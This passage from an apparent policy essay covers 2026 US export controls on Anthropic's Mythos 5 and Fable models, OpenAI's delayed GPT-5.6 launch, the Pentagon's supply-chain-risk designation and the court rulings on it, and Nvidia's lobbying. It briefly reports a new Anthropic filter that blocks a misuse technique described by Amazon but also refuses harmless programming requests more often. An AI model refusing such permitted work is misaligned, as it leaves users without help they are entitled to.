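On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became publicly available again on 1 July. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if the company doesn't meet these commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

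Anthropic also trained a new filter to block the technique Amazon described. The filter succeeds more than 99 percent of the time but refuses harmless programming requests more often. The company promised government testers expanded early access to its most capable models, help from its staff and a large allocation of computing power. The June order had left much of this up to developers. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary procedure.

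OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and delayed the public launch at the government's request, without needing a letter, although Sam Altman complained that the process was not "optimal". This counts against the view that the administration restrained only a company it disliked. However, OpenAI could negotiate before its launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product from its customers.

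### The Pentagon's designation and the courts

The administration already had a reason to dislike Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the company had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers an adversary might use for sabotage. When Lutnick's letter became public, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

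Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August, a federal court in California ruled that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

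In this dispute, the company wanted limits on dangerous uses of AI and the government wanted no such limits. This shows that a government that defies a company is not necessarily protecting the public. Officials can use a security power to weaken a safety restriction as well as to impose one.

### Money and political favour

Nvidia's case comes closer to capture than Anthropic's. Policy moved towards the company's position after deliberate and effective lobbying, which meets two of Carpenter and Moss's requirements. The third, a loss to the public, depends on the disputed argument about Chinese dependence. The trade talks are also a serious rival explanation for the shift. The government tightened the rules again after Huang lost his standing, which suggests that Nvidia's influence depended heavily on his access to the president.

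Money alone does not explain why the two companies fared so differently, since Anthropic was also extremely valuable and also lobbied. Huang praised Trump's policies and agreed to give the government a share of the revenue when Trump asked for one, whereas Amodei had publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. The products also differed, so hostility toward Anthropic is only one possible reason for the June letter. Lutnick lifted the controls within three weeks, which would be odd if he had mainly wanted to punish the company.

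A company's political relations matter more when the government regulates by private letter, because officials choose which company receives one, whereas a published threshold applies to every company that crosses it. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat at the July hearing, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through such letters. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Under a statute of that kind, Anthropic could still have faced a ban, but officials would have had to show why Fable needed one when, by Anthropic's tests, weaker models could do the same thing.
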